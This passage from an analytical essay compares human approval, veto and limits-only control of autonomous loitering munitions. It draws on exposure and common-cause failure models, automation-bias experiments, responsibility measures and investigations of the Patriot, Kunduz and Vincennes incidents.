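Time is short for only ten of the mission's 120 minutes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends human approval where long periods are available between decisions, which describes the rest of this mission quite well. The workload argument against approval therefore applies only to those ten minutes, and it would be odd to give up approval for the whole two hours because of it.

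### Area, time and civilian traffic

Planners can reduce the danger to civilians by reducing exposure, the number of civilian objects that the munitions can expect to meet and mistake for targets:

expected encounters = area × time × rate

The rate is the number of civilian objects matching the target profile that the munitions come across per square kilometre per hour. At a rate of 0.02, the mission has 25 × 2 × 0.02 = 1 expected encounter. Halving both the area and the time reduces this to 0.25. If encounters are independent, the chance of at least one falls from 63 to 22 per cent.

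The fourfold reduction holds whatever the rate is, but the figure of one encounter depends on the rate, which planners will rarely know well. Suppose surveillance covers the whole valley for two hours on three evenings and records no civilian object that the weapon would mistake for a launcher. Planners would get this result about 5 per cent of the time if the true rate were 0.02, and about 22 per cent of the time if it were half that. Three such evenings are therefore only just enough to rule out one expected encounter at the usual 95 per cent confidence, and not enough to rule out half of one. They also provide no evidence about an evening when rain is coming and the harvest is still in the field.

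The formula assigns the second hour the same risk as the first, which is probably too low. Boulanin and colleagues note that the consequences of an attack generally become less predictable as more time and distance separate the decision from the strike. Cutting the last hour, when the planners' information is oldest, may therefore reduce the risk by more than the formula indicates.

A smaller mission also finds fewer launchers. If launchers and tractors are both spread evenly, shrinking the search reduces encounters with both by the same proportion, so the number of civilian objects hit per launcher destroyed stays the same. To improve that ratio, planners have to choose a place and time where launchers are common and tractors are rare.

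The table combines the workload and exposure figures to give the expected number of civilian objects attacked. It assumes that any civilian object turns up during the busy ten minutes, which is a bad case, and that the operator wrongly approves for attack one in ten of the civilian objects reviewed. In the smaller mission, the busy period produces only 15 candidates, so one operator has just enough time to review them all.

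| Rule | 25 km² for two hours | 12.5 km² for one hour |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Veto | 0.55 | 0.025 |
| Limits only | 1 | 0.25 |

In the larger mission, the civilian object has a 0.5 probability of being among the 15 candidates the operator reviews. Under the approval rule, the munitions attack it only if the operator reviews it and makes a mistake, so the probability of an attack is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Under the veto rule, they also attack it if the operator does not review it, which adds 0.5 and raises the probability to 0.55.

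When the mission is too big for the operator to keep up with, a veto does worse here than tight limits with no operator. This suggests that having a person watch is not enough to make a veto safe. The difference between veto and approval disappears once the operator can keep up, so it comes from overload rather than the veto itself.

Approval over the larger area and limits alone over the smaller one each lead to about 15 attacks, so the two can be compared fairly. Approval comes out five times better, but only because the operator is assumed to approve attacks on a tenth of the civilian objects. If the operator approved attacks on half of them, the two would be equal. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which concerns AI agents in finance, cites research showing that the effectiveness of human approval varies with workload, interface design, familiarity and time, so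 no single error rate fits every operator. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in *Ethik und Militär*, points out that a weapon's reliability depends on the place and the user, so a single figure is not enough for the weapon either.

### Checks that fail together

Defenders of distributed control can object that the limits-only row leaves out how many people check the limits. Suppose a road is missing from the planners' map, and an analyst, a lawyer and the commander each have a chance to notice. If each misses the error with probability 0.1, independently of the others, all three miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand.

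They may not miss it for unrelated reasons. All three may be looking at the same map. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: one fault defeats several safeguards at once because all of them depend on the same thing. If each of k checks misses an error with probability p, and a share β of the misses has a common cause, the probability that all of them fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

The first term covers errors missed because a shared cause defeats every check, and the second covers errors missed because the checks all fail for separate reasons. With p = 0.1, k = 3 and β = 0.2, the first term is 0.02 and the second is about 0.0005. Together, the three checks miss roughly one error in fifty, twenty times as many as before.

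Adding checks shrinks only the second term, which is already tiny. Nine independent checks would miss one error in a billion, but nine checks with β = 0.2 still miss one in fifty. Halving β helps far more, lowering the miss rate for three checks to about one in 93. Whatever the values of β and p, the probability of failure can't fall below βp, however many people sign. An armed force with nine control points and one source of information therefore has much less protection than it appears to have on paper.

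The formula adapts the beta-factor model, which Fleming developed for redundant equipment. It splits each component's failure rate into independent failures and shared events that disable the whole group, and β is the shared fraction. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) describes it as still the default model of common-cause failure in safety standards such as IEC 61508. The paper puts β at roughly 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share their environment, design or maintenance. It labels 20 per cent "poorly separated". *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes a scoring method for digital control systems in nuclear plants that gives a β of 0.3 for the worst possible scores. By hardware standards, then, 0.2 indicates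 a poor design but not an absurd one. Even β = 0.01 would double the failure rate of three checks, from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand.

The model may fit people reading a map less well than it fits pumps. It assumes that a shared cause makes every check fail, but a bad map might only make the error harder to see. Suppose the light is poor on half of all missions, and each check then independently has a one in five chance of missing the error, while on the other half no check misses it. Each check still misses one error in ten overall, and when one check misses an error, any other still has a one in five chance of missing it too. But all three fail together in only 0.4 per cent of cases, not the 2 per cent the formula gives. The formula may therefore overstate the chance that all three checks fail when shared conditions only make the task harder.

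It may be too optimistic about shared information. If one infrared camera provides the only picture of an object, and a tarpaulin makes a trailer look like a launcher, the analyst, the lawyer and the operator all see a launcher. For that kind of error, β is close to 1, and three checks give little more protection than one. An AI label passed down the chain has much the same effect. A lawyer who receives a file headed "rocket launcher" considers whether attacking a rocket launcher is lawful and concludes that it is. Accident investigations have found cases of people acting together on the same false information.

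Using a second AI model to check the first doesn't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which paired up 15 open-weight models from five families, both models in a pair accepted 13.3 per cent of false claims. Reading the models' internal activations instead of their written answers cut this to 9.1 per cent, but only because the readings were more accurate; their errors were at least as correlated. Both studies tested language models, so the percentages don't apply to target-recognition systems, but target-recognition models with similar origins probably also tend to make the same mistakes.

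Checks are worth counting separately only if they draw on different sources or judgments. For example, a radar could confirm what the camera shows, a scout could look at the road, or an analyst could judge the picture before seeing the software's label.

Time can also be a common cause of failure. Every check made before launch assumes that the valley will stay as it was, so all of those checks fail together when four people return to work at seven. This is the best argument for a live operator in the calculation, and it doesn't require operators to be especially good at their job, because a mediocre check can add more than an excellent one if it fails for different reasons from the existing checks. But an operator who sees only the weapon's picture and match score shares its mistakes about what an object is, and can correct the planners only about what has changed.

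### The rules side by side

| | Approval | Veto | Limits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 of the 30 candidates in ten minutes with one operator | Machine speed, with half the candidates unreviewed | Machine speed |
| Lost communications | Attacks stop | Attacks stop or the veto disappears, depending on how engineers set the weapon | Attacks continue, and nobody can pass on new information |
| Error catching | Can catch late changes and some misidentifications | The same, but only for candidates reviewed in time | Can catch planning errors at leisure, but nothing after launch |
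| Accountability | A named person for each attack, who may have had little influence | A named person, who can plead lack of time | The commander who set the limits, and many contributors |
| Cost | Up to three operators at the peak, and a protected link | The same if the veto is to be real | No live operators, but more intelligence work and testing |
| Outside verification | Needs access to the operator's log | Needs the log, and silence may mean consent or inattention | Outsiders can compare strikes with the area and hours, if the state discloses them |

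The limits-only rule has its clearest advantage when communications are lost. Military uncrewed aircraft have typically needed at least one operator each, but *GURU* (2026) describes trials by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including with communications offline and without GPS. The trials show that aircraft can keep flying a mission together when the link fails, but not that they should keep choosing targets, and *GURU* leaves authorisation with the human. Under the approval rule, a commander could let the munitions keep searching without a link and hold their attacks until it returned. If a launcher is about to fire, however, waiting may also lead to deaths.

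The savings in staff are uncertain. Boulanin and colleagues report a formula by the roboticists Murphy and Burke for the number of people needed to run robots safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload and a safety officer. If each munition counts as one vehicle with one payload, fifteen of them need 31 people. No armed force is likely to staff cheap munitions that way, but the formula suggests that one operator with fifteen video feeds falls far short of good practice. Weapons without an operator still need people to support them. The article on reliability estimates that a human rifleman needs only a rifle, while a robotic one would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist.

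The approval rule is attractive for accountability because someone has always approved the attack. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) uses information theory to measure how much of a system's outcome is due to the human and how much to the machine, and applies the measure to an autonomous weapon with some human involvement in each engagement. The human share is often low, even when the human has major functions. An operator whose only information comes from the munition, and who almost always approves, hardly changes what happens. The model leaves out time pressure and assumes full knowledge of how the human and the machine perform, so it can't establish how much the operator in this mission contributes. But its results weaken the claim that approval automatically makes someone responsible in more than name. Using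 limits alone leaves the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

Outsiders would have trouble verifying any of the rules. The same munition could work under all three with a change of software, and its wreckage wouldn't show whether anyone had pressed a button. An inspector with access to the logs could better judge whether operators had reviewed the strikes they approved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes measuring how long approvers take and how often they refuse, and inserting harmless false proposals to see whether they notice. Thirty approvals by one operator in ten minutes would indicate cursory review, because the operator can't have spent more than 20 seconds on each on average. But armed forces seldom share such logs. Limits are in one respect easier to check than approvals,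 because a strike outside the permitted area leaves evidence on the ground, but the state must have recorded the limits beforehand somewhere it could not alter them.

### Rules that vary with the mission

A state need not choose one rule for every mission. McFarland finds that humanitarian law requires no fixed degree of human intervention, only that people can intervene enough to meet their obligations in the operation at hand. Amoroso and Tamburrini develop a similar idea into a system of "if-then" rules, which they also set out more briefly in *Filling the Empty Box*. The "if" part covers what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon behaves, and the "then" part sets the level of control. Their default is strict because of uncertainty about how such weapons will behave.

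The invented mission does badly on all three criteria. It is an offensive search for targets nobody has located in advance, it takes place over farmland, and the munitions loiter, which Amoroso and Tamburrini treat as a compelling reason for more human control. It therefore falls under the default, levels 1 and 2, where a human chooses the targets. Even the approval rule, at level 3, would be too lax. Their position is a middle one because it requires different levels of control for different missions, rather than a moderate level for all of them.

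Level 3 could be enough over empty desert. The example given is the SGR-A1, a South Korean robot sentry on the edge of the demilitarised zone, where a person can check whether someone in front of the gun is surrendering or wounded. If the munitions were only shooting down rockets aimed at a base, a veto would be enough. States would tell one another which weapons they were exempting from the default and why, which would at least give outsiders something to check.

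The scheme handles the workload problem sensibly, since it relaxes control mainly where decisions come fastest and civilians are least likely to be present. It handles quantities less well. At the rate used above, a munition that loiters for five minutes over one square kilometre has an expected exposure of about 0.002, and one that searches the whole valley for two hours has an exposure of 1, yet the scheme counts both as loitering. States could write an exposure limit into the "if" part, but they would have to agree on how to estimate the rate, which is hard to do from three evenings of surveillance. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues likewise argue in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that regulating these weapons through risk management requires a shared way of assessing the risks.

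The flat ban on level 5 is also open to challenge. The article on reliability describes a hypothetical autonomous system that clears an enemy trench and can operate only there and for a short period. An army may shell the same trench without reassessing the attack between shells, so it is hard to see why the machine needs more supervision than the artillery. One reason is that a machine inside the trench may meet people trying to surrender, but this concern is much weaker for a machine that attacks only empty vehicles.

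A mission can also change category while under way. Munitions launched to protect a base from rockets may have the fuel and software to attack the launchers. If they do, the required control rises from a veto to a human choice of target. Engineers can build in a boundary that the munitions may not cross. Otherwise, someone has to notice the change and have a working communications link to them.

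## What experiments show about operators, teams and chains of command

The comparison of the three rules assumed that an operator wrongly approves attacks on one in ten of the civilian objects they review, and that people who check the same plan will sometimes miss the same error. Experiments can test both assumptions and show whether people in a long chain of command still feel responsible for what it does. Most participants so far have been students or members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers.

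### One operator

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no warning.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft, with some features partly or wholly hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave a recommendation, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters described this teammate as either a human analyst or an AI, and as either thoroughly tested or still in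 testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. Some of them changed from a wrong answer to a right one, so this figure doesn't measure gullibility. They also had little reason to trust their own judgment, having got only 53 per cent of the practice rounds right, when guessing would give 50. By the paper's estimates, people with the least background in AI changed their answer on an AI's advice 20 per cent of the time, people with a middling background 25 per cent, and people with the most 16 per cent. A short introductory course might therefore make operators rely on AI more. But the experimenters measured people's background rather than assigning it, so something else about these people may explain the pattern.

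Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilian participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both.

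This result is encouraging for the single-operator model, although military training may not explain it. The cadets were volunteers, knew more about AI than the civilians and got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with the civilians' 52 per cent. They also took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of the trials counted. This figure seems to include rounds in which the participant had already given the right answer, because the number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. It may therefore overstate how much participants distrusted the AI.

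The 8 per cent figure has a similar problem and understates the cadets' errors. It counts only changed answers, so it leaves out cadets who misidentified the aircraft and then got the same wrong answer from the AI. If the cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 23 per cent of their first answers were wrong. Adding the 8 per cent that they switched means roughly three in ten final answers were wrong when the AI was wrong.

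With that error rate instead of one in ten, the approval rule over the full valley would lead to an expected 0.15 attacks on civilian objects, up from 0.05. This is still better than the 0.25 for tight limits alone, but the advantage is half as large. Recognising aircraft in pictures is a different task from distinguishing tractors from launchers, so an armed force would have to measure the error rate for its own weapon and crews.

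Both aircraft experiments tested only errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more for a loitering weapon, because the operator is there largely to notice what the planners and the software missed, such as farm workers returning to a field. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator and gave half of them an automated aid. The students with the aid had a far lower response rate than those using only their instruments.

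More reliable automation can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An operator who has seen a weapon identify 200 targets correctly has little reason to expect a mistake on the next target, and no practice at spotting mistakes.

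The participants in the aircraft experiments also judged one object at a time. Someone supervising fifteen munitions must first decide which picture to look at, so their error rate would probably be higher than the participants'.

### Two people instead of one

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that adding a second person did not reduce two kinds of error. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to overlook a problem that the automation failed to indicate, and just as likely to follow an automated instruction that other information contradicted.

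The two-person crew did no better than one person, although it should have done far better if its members missed problems independently. Perhaps both trusted the same displays for the same reasons, or each left part of the monitoring to the other. In the layered-check formula, β was close to 1. A single study can't rule out a modest benefit, but this one is evidence against assuming that a second person halves the risk.

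Skitka and colleagues also taught some participants about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Training may therefore help an operator reject a bad recommendation without making them any better at noticing the farm workers.

Holding people accountable doesn't reliably make them check the automation either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of computerised "glass" cockpits fly scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply tend to feel accountable. Still, the experiment suggests that making an officer formally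 accountable for a mission is not enough to make the officer check it.

The pilots were also prone to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. An inquiry into a bad strike therefore needs a recording of the operator's screen as well as the operator's account.

Social loafing is psychologists' term for people putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes an experiment in which people searched images that a first inspector had already marked. The experimenters scripted a highly reliable first inspector because earlier research suggested that people are more likely to loaf when their partner performs well. Studies with a moderately reliable partner had found no loafing, and a poor partner can make people work harder.

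This is awkward for distributed control, because a competent military staff creates the conditions in which loafing is most likely. A lawyer receives a target file from analysts who are nearly always right, and the commander then receives the same file with the lawyer's approval. An armed force could ask a second analyst to judge the picture before seeing the first one's conclusion. That would remove the temptation to rely on a colleague, but it takes more work and isn't possible at every stage, because a lawyer can't decide whether a target is lawful without knowing what the analysts think it is.

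### Giving, passing on and receiving orders

People in a chain may also check less carefully because they feel the outcome is not really their doing. Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018), in *Only giving orders?*, had volunteers take turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent gave the victim painful shocks, sometimes on the commander's orders and sometimes by free choice.

The experimenters measured sense of agency through intentional binding, rather than relying on asking people how responsible they felt. In intentional binding, people tend to perceive an action and its result as closer together in time when they feel that they caused the result. Agents showed a weaker sense of agency when they obeyed orders than when they chose freely. The commanders' sense of agency was reduced too, so it didn't simply pass from the agents to them.

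A targeting chain also contains many people who neither originate an order nor carry it out. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, participants' feelings of responsibility differed between giving orders and passing them on, but their estimates of the time interval, a measure of the sense of agency, did not. The experiment had no condition in which participants acted directly, so it can't show whether both roles weaken the sense of agency or neither does.

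These results give some support to Renic and Schwarz's fear that a division of labour weakens restraint. They do not support the single-operator model, however, because an operator under orders to approve targets is in much the same position as the agent who obeys. A weak sense of agency also does not necessarily lead to bad decisions, since a planner who feels remote from a strike may still check the map carefully. The experiments also involved short chains and immediate, non-lethal harm, whereas military planners may work days before an attack on people they never see.

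Such feelings may be open to change. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* cites an earlier study in which training that emphasised responsibility strengthened people's sense of agency. This finding and the result on pilots give armed forces a reason to try such training at every stage, though neither study tested it on a targeting staff.

### How much the operator contributes

People can feel responsible for an outcome that they hardly influenced. Douer and Meyer measure the influence itself. Let Z be the outcome, such as whether a weapon attacks a particular object, and let Y be everything that the machine measures, concludes and recommends. The operator's share of causal responsibility is

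Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Z) is the initial uncertainty about the outcome, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. In the model, this remaining uncertainty must come from the operator. A share of 0 means that the machine's output determines the outcome, and a share of 1 means that the outcome is independent of the machine.

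For example, suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets. The operator overrules 2 per cent of its decisions in each direction, and its output doesn't predict which ones. H(Z) is then 1 bit and H(Z | Y) is about 0.14 bits, so the operator's share is 14 per cent.

In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, the operator has the final say on every attack. Yet the operator's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from similar objects, and is close to zero when the machine is three times as good. The model gives the same share whether the operator must approve each attack or can only veto it, because it ignores time pressure. These figures assume that the operator and the designers weigh mistakes in the same way. If they weigh them very differently, the operator's share can reach 40 to 50 per cent even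 when the machine is three times as good.

A case from an Israeli cheese factory shows how someone can formally make a decision but contribute nothing to it. Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019), in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*, studied an operator who watches over 30 milk containers. When a sensor indicates that a container is empty, the operator decides whether to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor indicates that a container is empty when it still holds milk. The factory has roughly 3,900 correct alerts for every false one.

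Operators estimate that they can tell whether a container is empty nine times out of ten. But correct alerts are so common that even when an operator believes a container is full, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Checking an empty container costs 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full one costs 5,040. The expected cost of checking is therefore about 748 shekels, compared with about 11 for pressing the button to flush the container, so a sensible operator always presses it. The sensor then determines what happens, so H(Z | Y) is zero and so is the operator's share.

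The researchers asked five people at the factory about an operator who followed a sensor and flushed away 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator thought the worker bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the worker fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Five opinions don't prove much, but they illustrate how an organisation can blame an operator for doing what anyone in that position should have done.

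In this scenario, the shift manager had filled the container half an hour earlier but was away from the control room. The person most likely to know the alert was false was therefore not the one who had to respond. This favours distributed control, as long as somebody gets the information to the operator in time.

A larger human share doesn't necessarily make a system safer. By the formula, an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 per cent. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students in Tel Aviv judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle, with help from an imperfect classifier. When the task was hard and the classifier was good, the best use of the available information would have given the students a share of 12 per cent, but their actual share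 was 46 per cent. They gave the classifier too little weight and did worse than if they had followed it every time. A rule requiring a minimum human share could therefore lead to more mistaken strikes, unless the operator has useful information that the machine lacks.

The measure is also less useful for judging distributed control because it counts the work of everyone except the operator as part of the machine's share. The developers who chose the training data and the officer who set the match threshold both affect Y. An operator's share can therefore be zero even if other people controlled the attack.

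Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, extended the measure to past events. The new version estimates how much of the information behind one decision came from the person, and how reasonable the decision was given what the person knew. But it covers only one person and one machine, and no version for a whole chain appears to exist. One could try to divide the human share by measuring how much uncertainty each person's decision removes in turn, but the result would depend on the order in which people are counted. If a lawyer always agrees with an analyst, whoever is counted first gets the whole share for both.

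Other measures of responsibility do cover several people. Douer and Meyer describe one by Chockler and Halpern that gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes, mainly to other people's actions, that would make that person's choice decisive. If five people must all approve an attack, any one of them could have stopped it, so N is 0 and each is fully responsible. If only three approvals are needed and all five approve, two others would have to refuse before any one person's approval became decisive, so each has a responsibility of one third. This fits the view that responsibility need not shrink when people share it, but the measure does not account for probability. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proposes another method, which assigns blame partly according to what each party knew.

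### Testing a whole chain

Each experiment described here tests one or two links in a chain of command. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying teams next, because an armed force whose procedures lead people to trust an AI too much can cause errors even if no individual is biased.

A direct comparison of distributed and single-operator control would give every team five trained officers and the same total working hours, and vary only how the teams used them. If the distributed teams had more people or more time, any advantage might come from the extra work rather than from how control was divided. In some teams, all five officers would plan the mission and check its limits, and nobody could intervene after launch. In others, four would plan and each attack would need the fifth officer's approval. In the rest, four would plan and attacks would go ahead unless the fifth vetoed them.

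The experimenters would plant different errors, such as a road missing from the map, a trailer that looks like a launcher to the sensor, or civilians who arrive after launch. They would count mistaken attacks and missed targets, and ask each officer what they had known and how responsible they felt. In half the teams, officers would record their own judgement before seeing anyone else's, which would help show how far shared information makes checks fail together. To detect loafing, the experimenters would also need officers to do the same checks alone. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) made this kind of comparison between participants who inspected circuit boards alone and others who inspected boards that a robot had already checked.

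The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that planted errors lead to a mistaken attack in 10 per cent of missions under one rule and 5 per cent under another. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each rule needs about 430 missions. But missions by the same team are not fully independent. If each team runs 12 missions and the correlation between them is 0.05, each rule needs about 670 missions, or 56 teams. Testing all three rules would take 840 officers.

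Even that is optimistic, because officers who encounter an error in every mission will soon start looking for one. To reproduce the boredom and misplaced trust of real operations, most missions would have to contain no planted error, which would multiply the number of missions needed.

The result would also depend on which errors the experimenters introduced. A live operator should help more when civilians arrive after launch, and an extra planner should help more when the map is wrong. Researchers could measure each advantage in an experiment, but they would need records of real attacks and accidents to learn how often each kind of error occurs.

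## What accident investigations show

Official investigations of strikes that went wrong are among the fullest public records of how control of weapons is shared. Four American cases are especially useful because several people, procedures and machines already shared control in each. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In 2015 a gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, and in 2021 a drone strike in Kabul killed ten. Only the Patriot comes close to being an autonomous weapon, so the cases provide more evidence about the people around a weapon than about how software picks targets.

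### Faults that designers left to the operator

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in March and April 2003, according to the US Army. The system had classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, investigated these incidents. Its full report is classified, and the board acknowledged that it often had too little data to establish exact causes, but it identified three weaknesses. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very poorly. Batteries received so little information from other radars and aircraft that one could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

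That procedure suited heavy missile attacks. But in the 30 days of the war, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. With two million observations, a system that made one mistake in a million would make two. Demonstrating an error rate that low would take about three million trials without a mistake, which testers could hardly have run. But many training exercises had already exposed the fault in the identification system, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

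According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army had for twelve years trained control officers mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". The errors therefore came from design, training and a known equipment fault, long before the crews went on duty. The operators were the last control point, and most of the information they could have checked the software against was missing or unreliable.

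Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that this is part of a long trend, in which decades of automation in air defence have gradually reduced the operator's real part in decisions to fire. Their summary in the University of Hertfordshire's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems in 2050* describes the roles that remain as "minimal but at the same time impossibly complex". Operators do very little, but to do it well they would need to understand how the weapon reaches its conclusions, know what is happening around it and have time to think. Bode and Watts claim that operators lack all three under some conditions. The systems they studied most closely had all been involved in failures, so their work is better evidence of how an operator's role can become meaningless than of how often it does.

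The Patriot case partly supports distributed control. Requiring an operator to approve each shot would have achieved little as long as the operator had only the software's classification to identify the target. Engineers, trainers and whoever neglected the identification system had more control over the outcome than the operator did. Yet the board proposed more operator involvement, with new software, displays and training to make it possible. This is close to the additive version of distributed control, because the earlier layers would equip the operator rather than replace them.

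### Information that never reached the crew

Several headquarters had the location of the Kunduz hospital. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran the hospital, had sent the location to American and Afghan commands when the Taliban seized the city, and the US military had listed the hospital as a protected site since October 2014. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2015) traces how an aircrew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and then destroyed it.

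On the night of 2 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship took off 69 minutes early to support American special forces in Kunduz. The crew left without the usual briefing and information, and one of the aircraft's critical communications systems failed on the way. Over the city, the crew moved to avoid a threat from the ground, which made it harder to locate targets precisely.

Afghan troops were planning to clear a government compound that the Taliban had taken, 500 metres from the American position and out of sight. A controller on the ground, whose job was to direct aircraft, gave the crew coordinates for the compound, but they plotted to the middle of a field. The crew searched nearby, found a large compound about 300 metres away, which was the hospital, and asked whether it was the target. The controller asked the ground commander, who asked the Afghans. Within 15 seconds the Afghans' confirmation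 reached the crew, although neither the controller, the commander nor the Afghans could see the building from where they were.

The crew reported nine people in the compound, and the controller immediately declared them hostile on the grounds that the Taliban held it. When the aircraft later moved directly overhead, a crew member re-entered the original coordinates and saw a different compound, which was the real target. This was the best chance to catch the mistake. The crew asked for a description and was told of an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate, which roughly matched the hospital. One crew member complained that the controller was being "very vague". Nobody checked the hospital's position against the no-strike list, and the crew didn't give higher headquarters any coordinates until seconds before firing.

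The first rounds hit at 2:08. Staff from Doctors Without Borders (MSF) and the UN began reporting the attack to American commands at 2:19, but the commands took almost 20 minutes to realise which building the aircraft was shooting at. The crew fired 211 rounds and stopped at 2:38. The investigators counted 30 dead, while MSF later put the number at 42, including 14 of its staff.

This counts against distributed control as armed forces often practise it. Each headquarters that received the hospital's location did part of the job, but nobody made sure that the crew had it. Sanders's worry that people at each stage will leave compliance to someone else seems justified here. The proposed remedy included removing "unnecessary and parallel redundancy" among command systems so that the headquarters could work from the same information. It also included making each headquarters carry the risk that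 came with its power to approve operations, instead of passing that risk down.

The case doesn't support the single-operator model either. The ground commander approved the strike, and his initials went to the crew over the radio. The aircraft commander then gave consent. So two identifiable people with authority approved the attack, and both were wrong about what they were attacking. A technical limit might have stopped it, because the hospital's position was already in a database. If engineers had designed the aircraft to compare each aim point with that database and block the guns on a match, the crew would have had to stop and find out why. Such a limit works only for places that are listed correctly, but MSF had made sure that the hospital was.

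### One false belief shared by many people

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

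| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude in the ship's computer | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Just off the runway | The crew detected the aircraft |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | A supervisor reported a military identification code, and the crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship asked the task force commander to agree to an attack, and he did, provided that it warned the aircraft first. An officer told the captain that it was possibly a commercial flight |
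| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | The captain held fire while the warnings continued |
| 06:53 | 15 | About 11,400 feet | A petty officer began to report that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 feet | The ship launched two missiles, which hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The airliner sent only an ordinary air traffic code. The supervisor had left his equipment's range setting on the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and it had probably picked up a military aircraft parked there. Once the label "F-14" had spread, people interpreted later evidence to fit it. The petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own screen showed it climbing. Three colleagues supported his report, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was not clear they had reached that conclusion independently. The officer advising the captain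 on air threats passed the report on without looking at the correct altitude on the console in front of him. Another man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet at six miles. The airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

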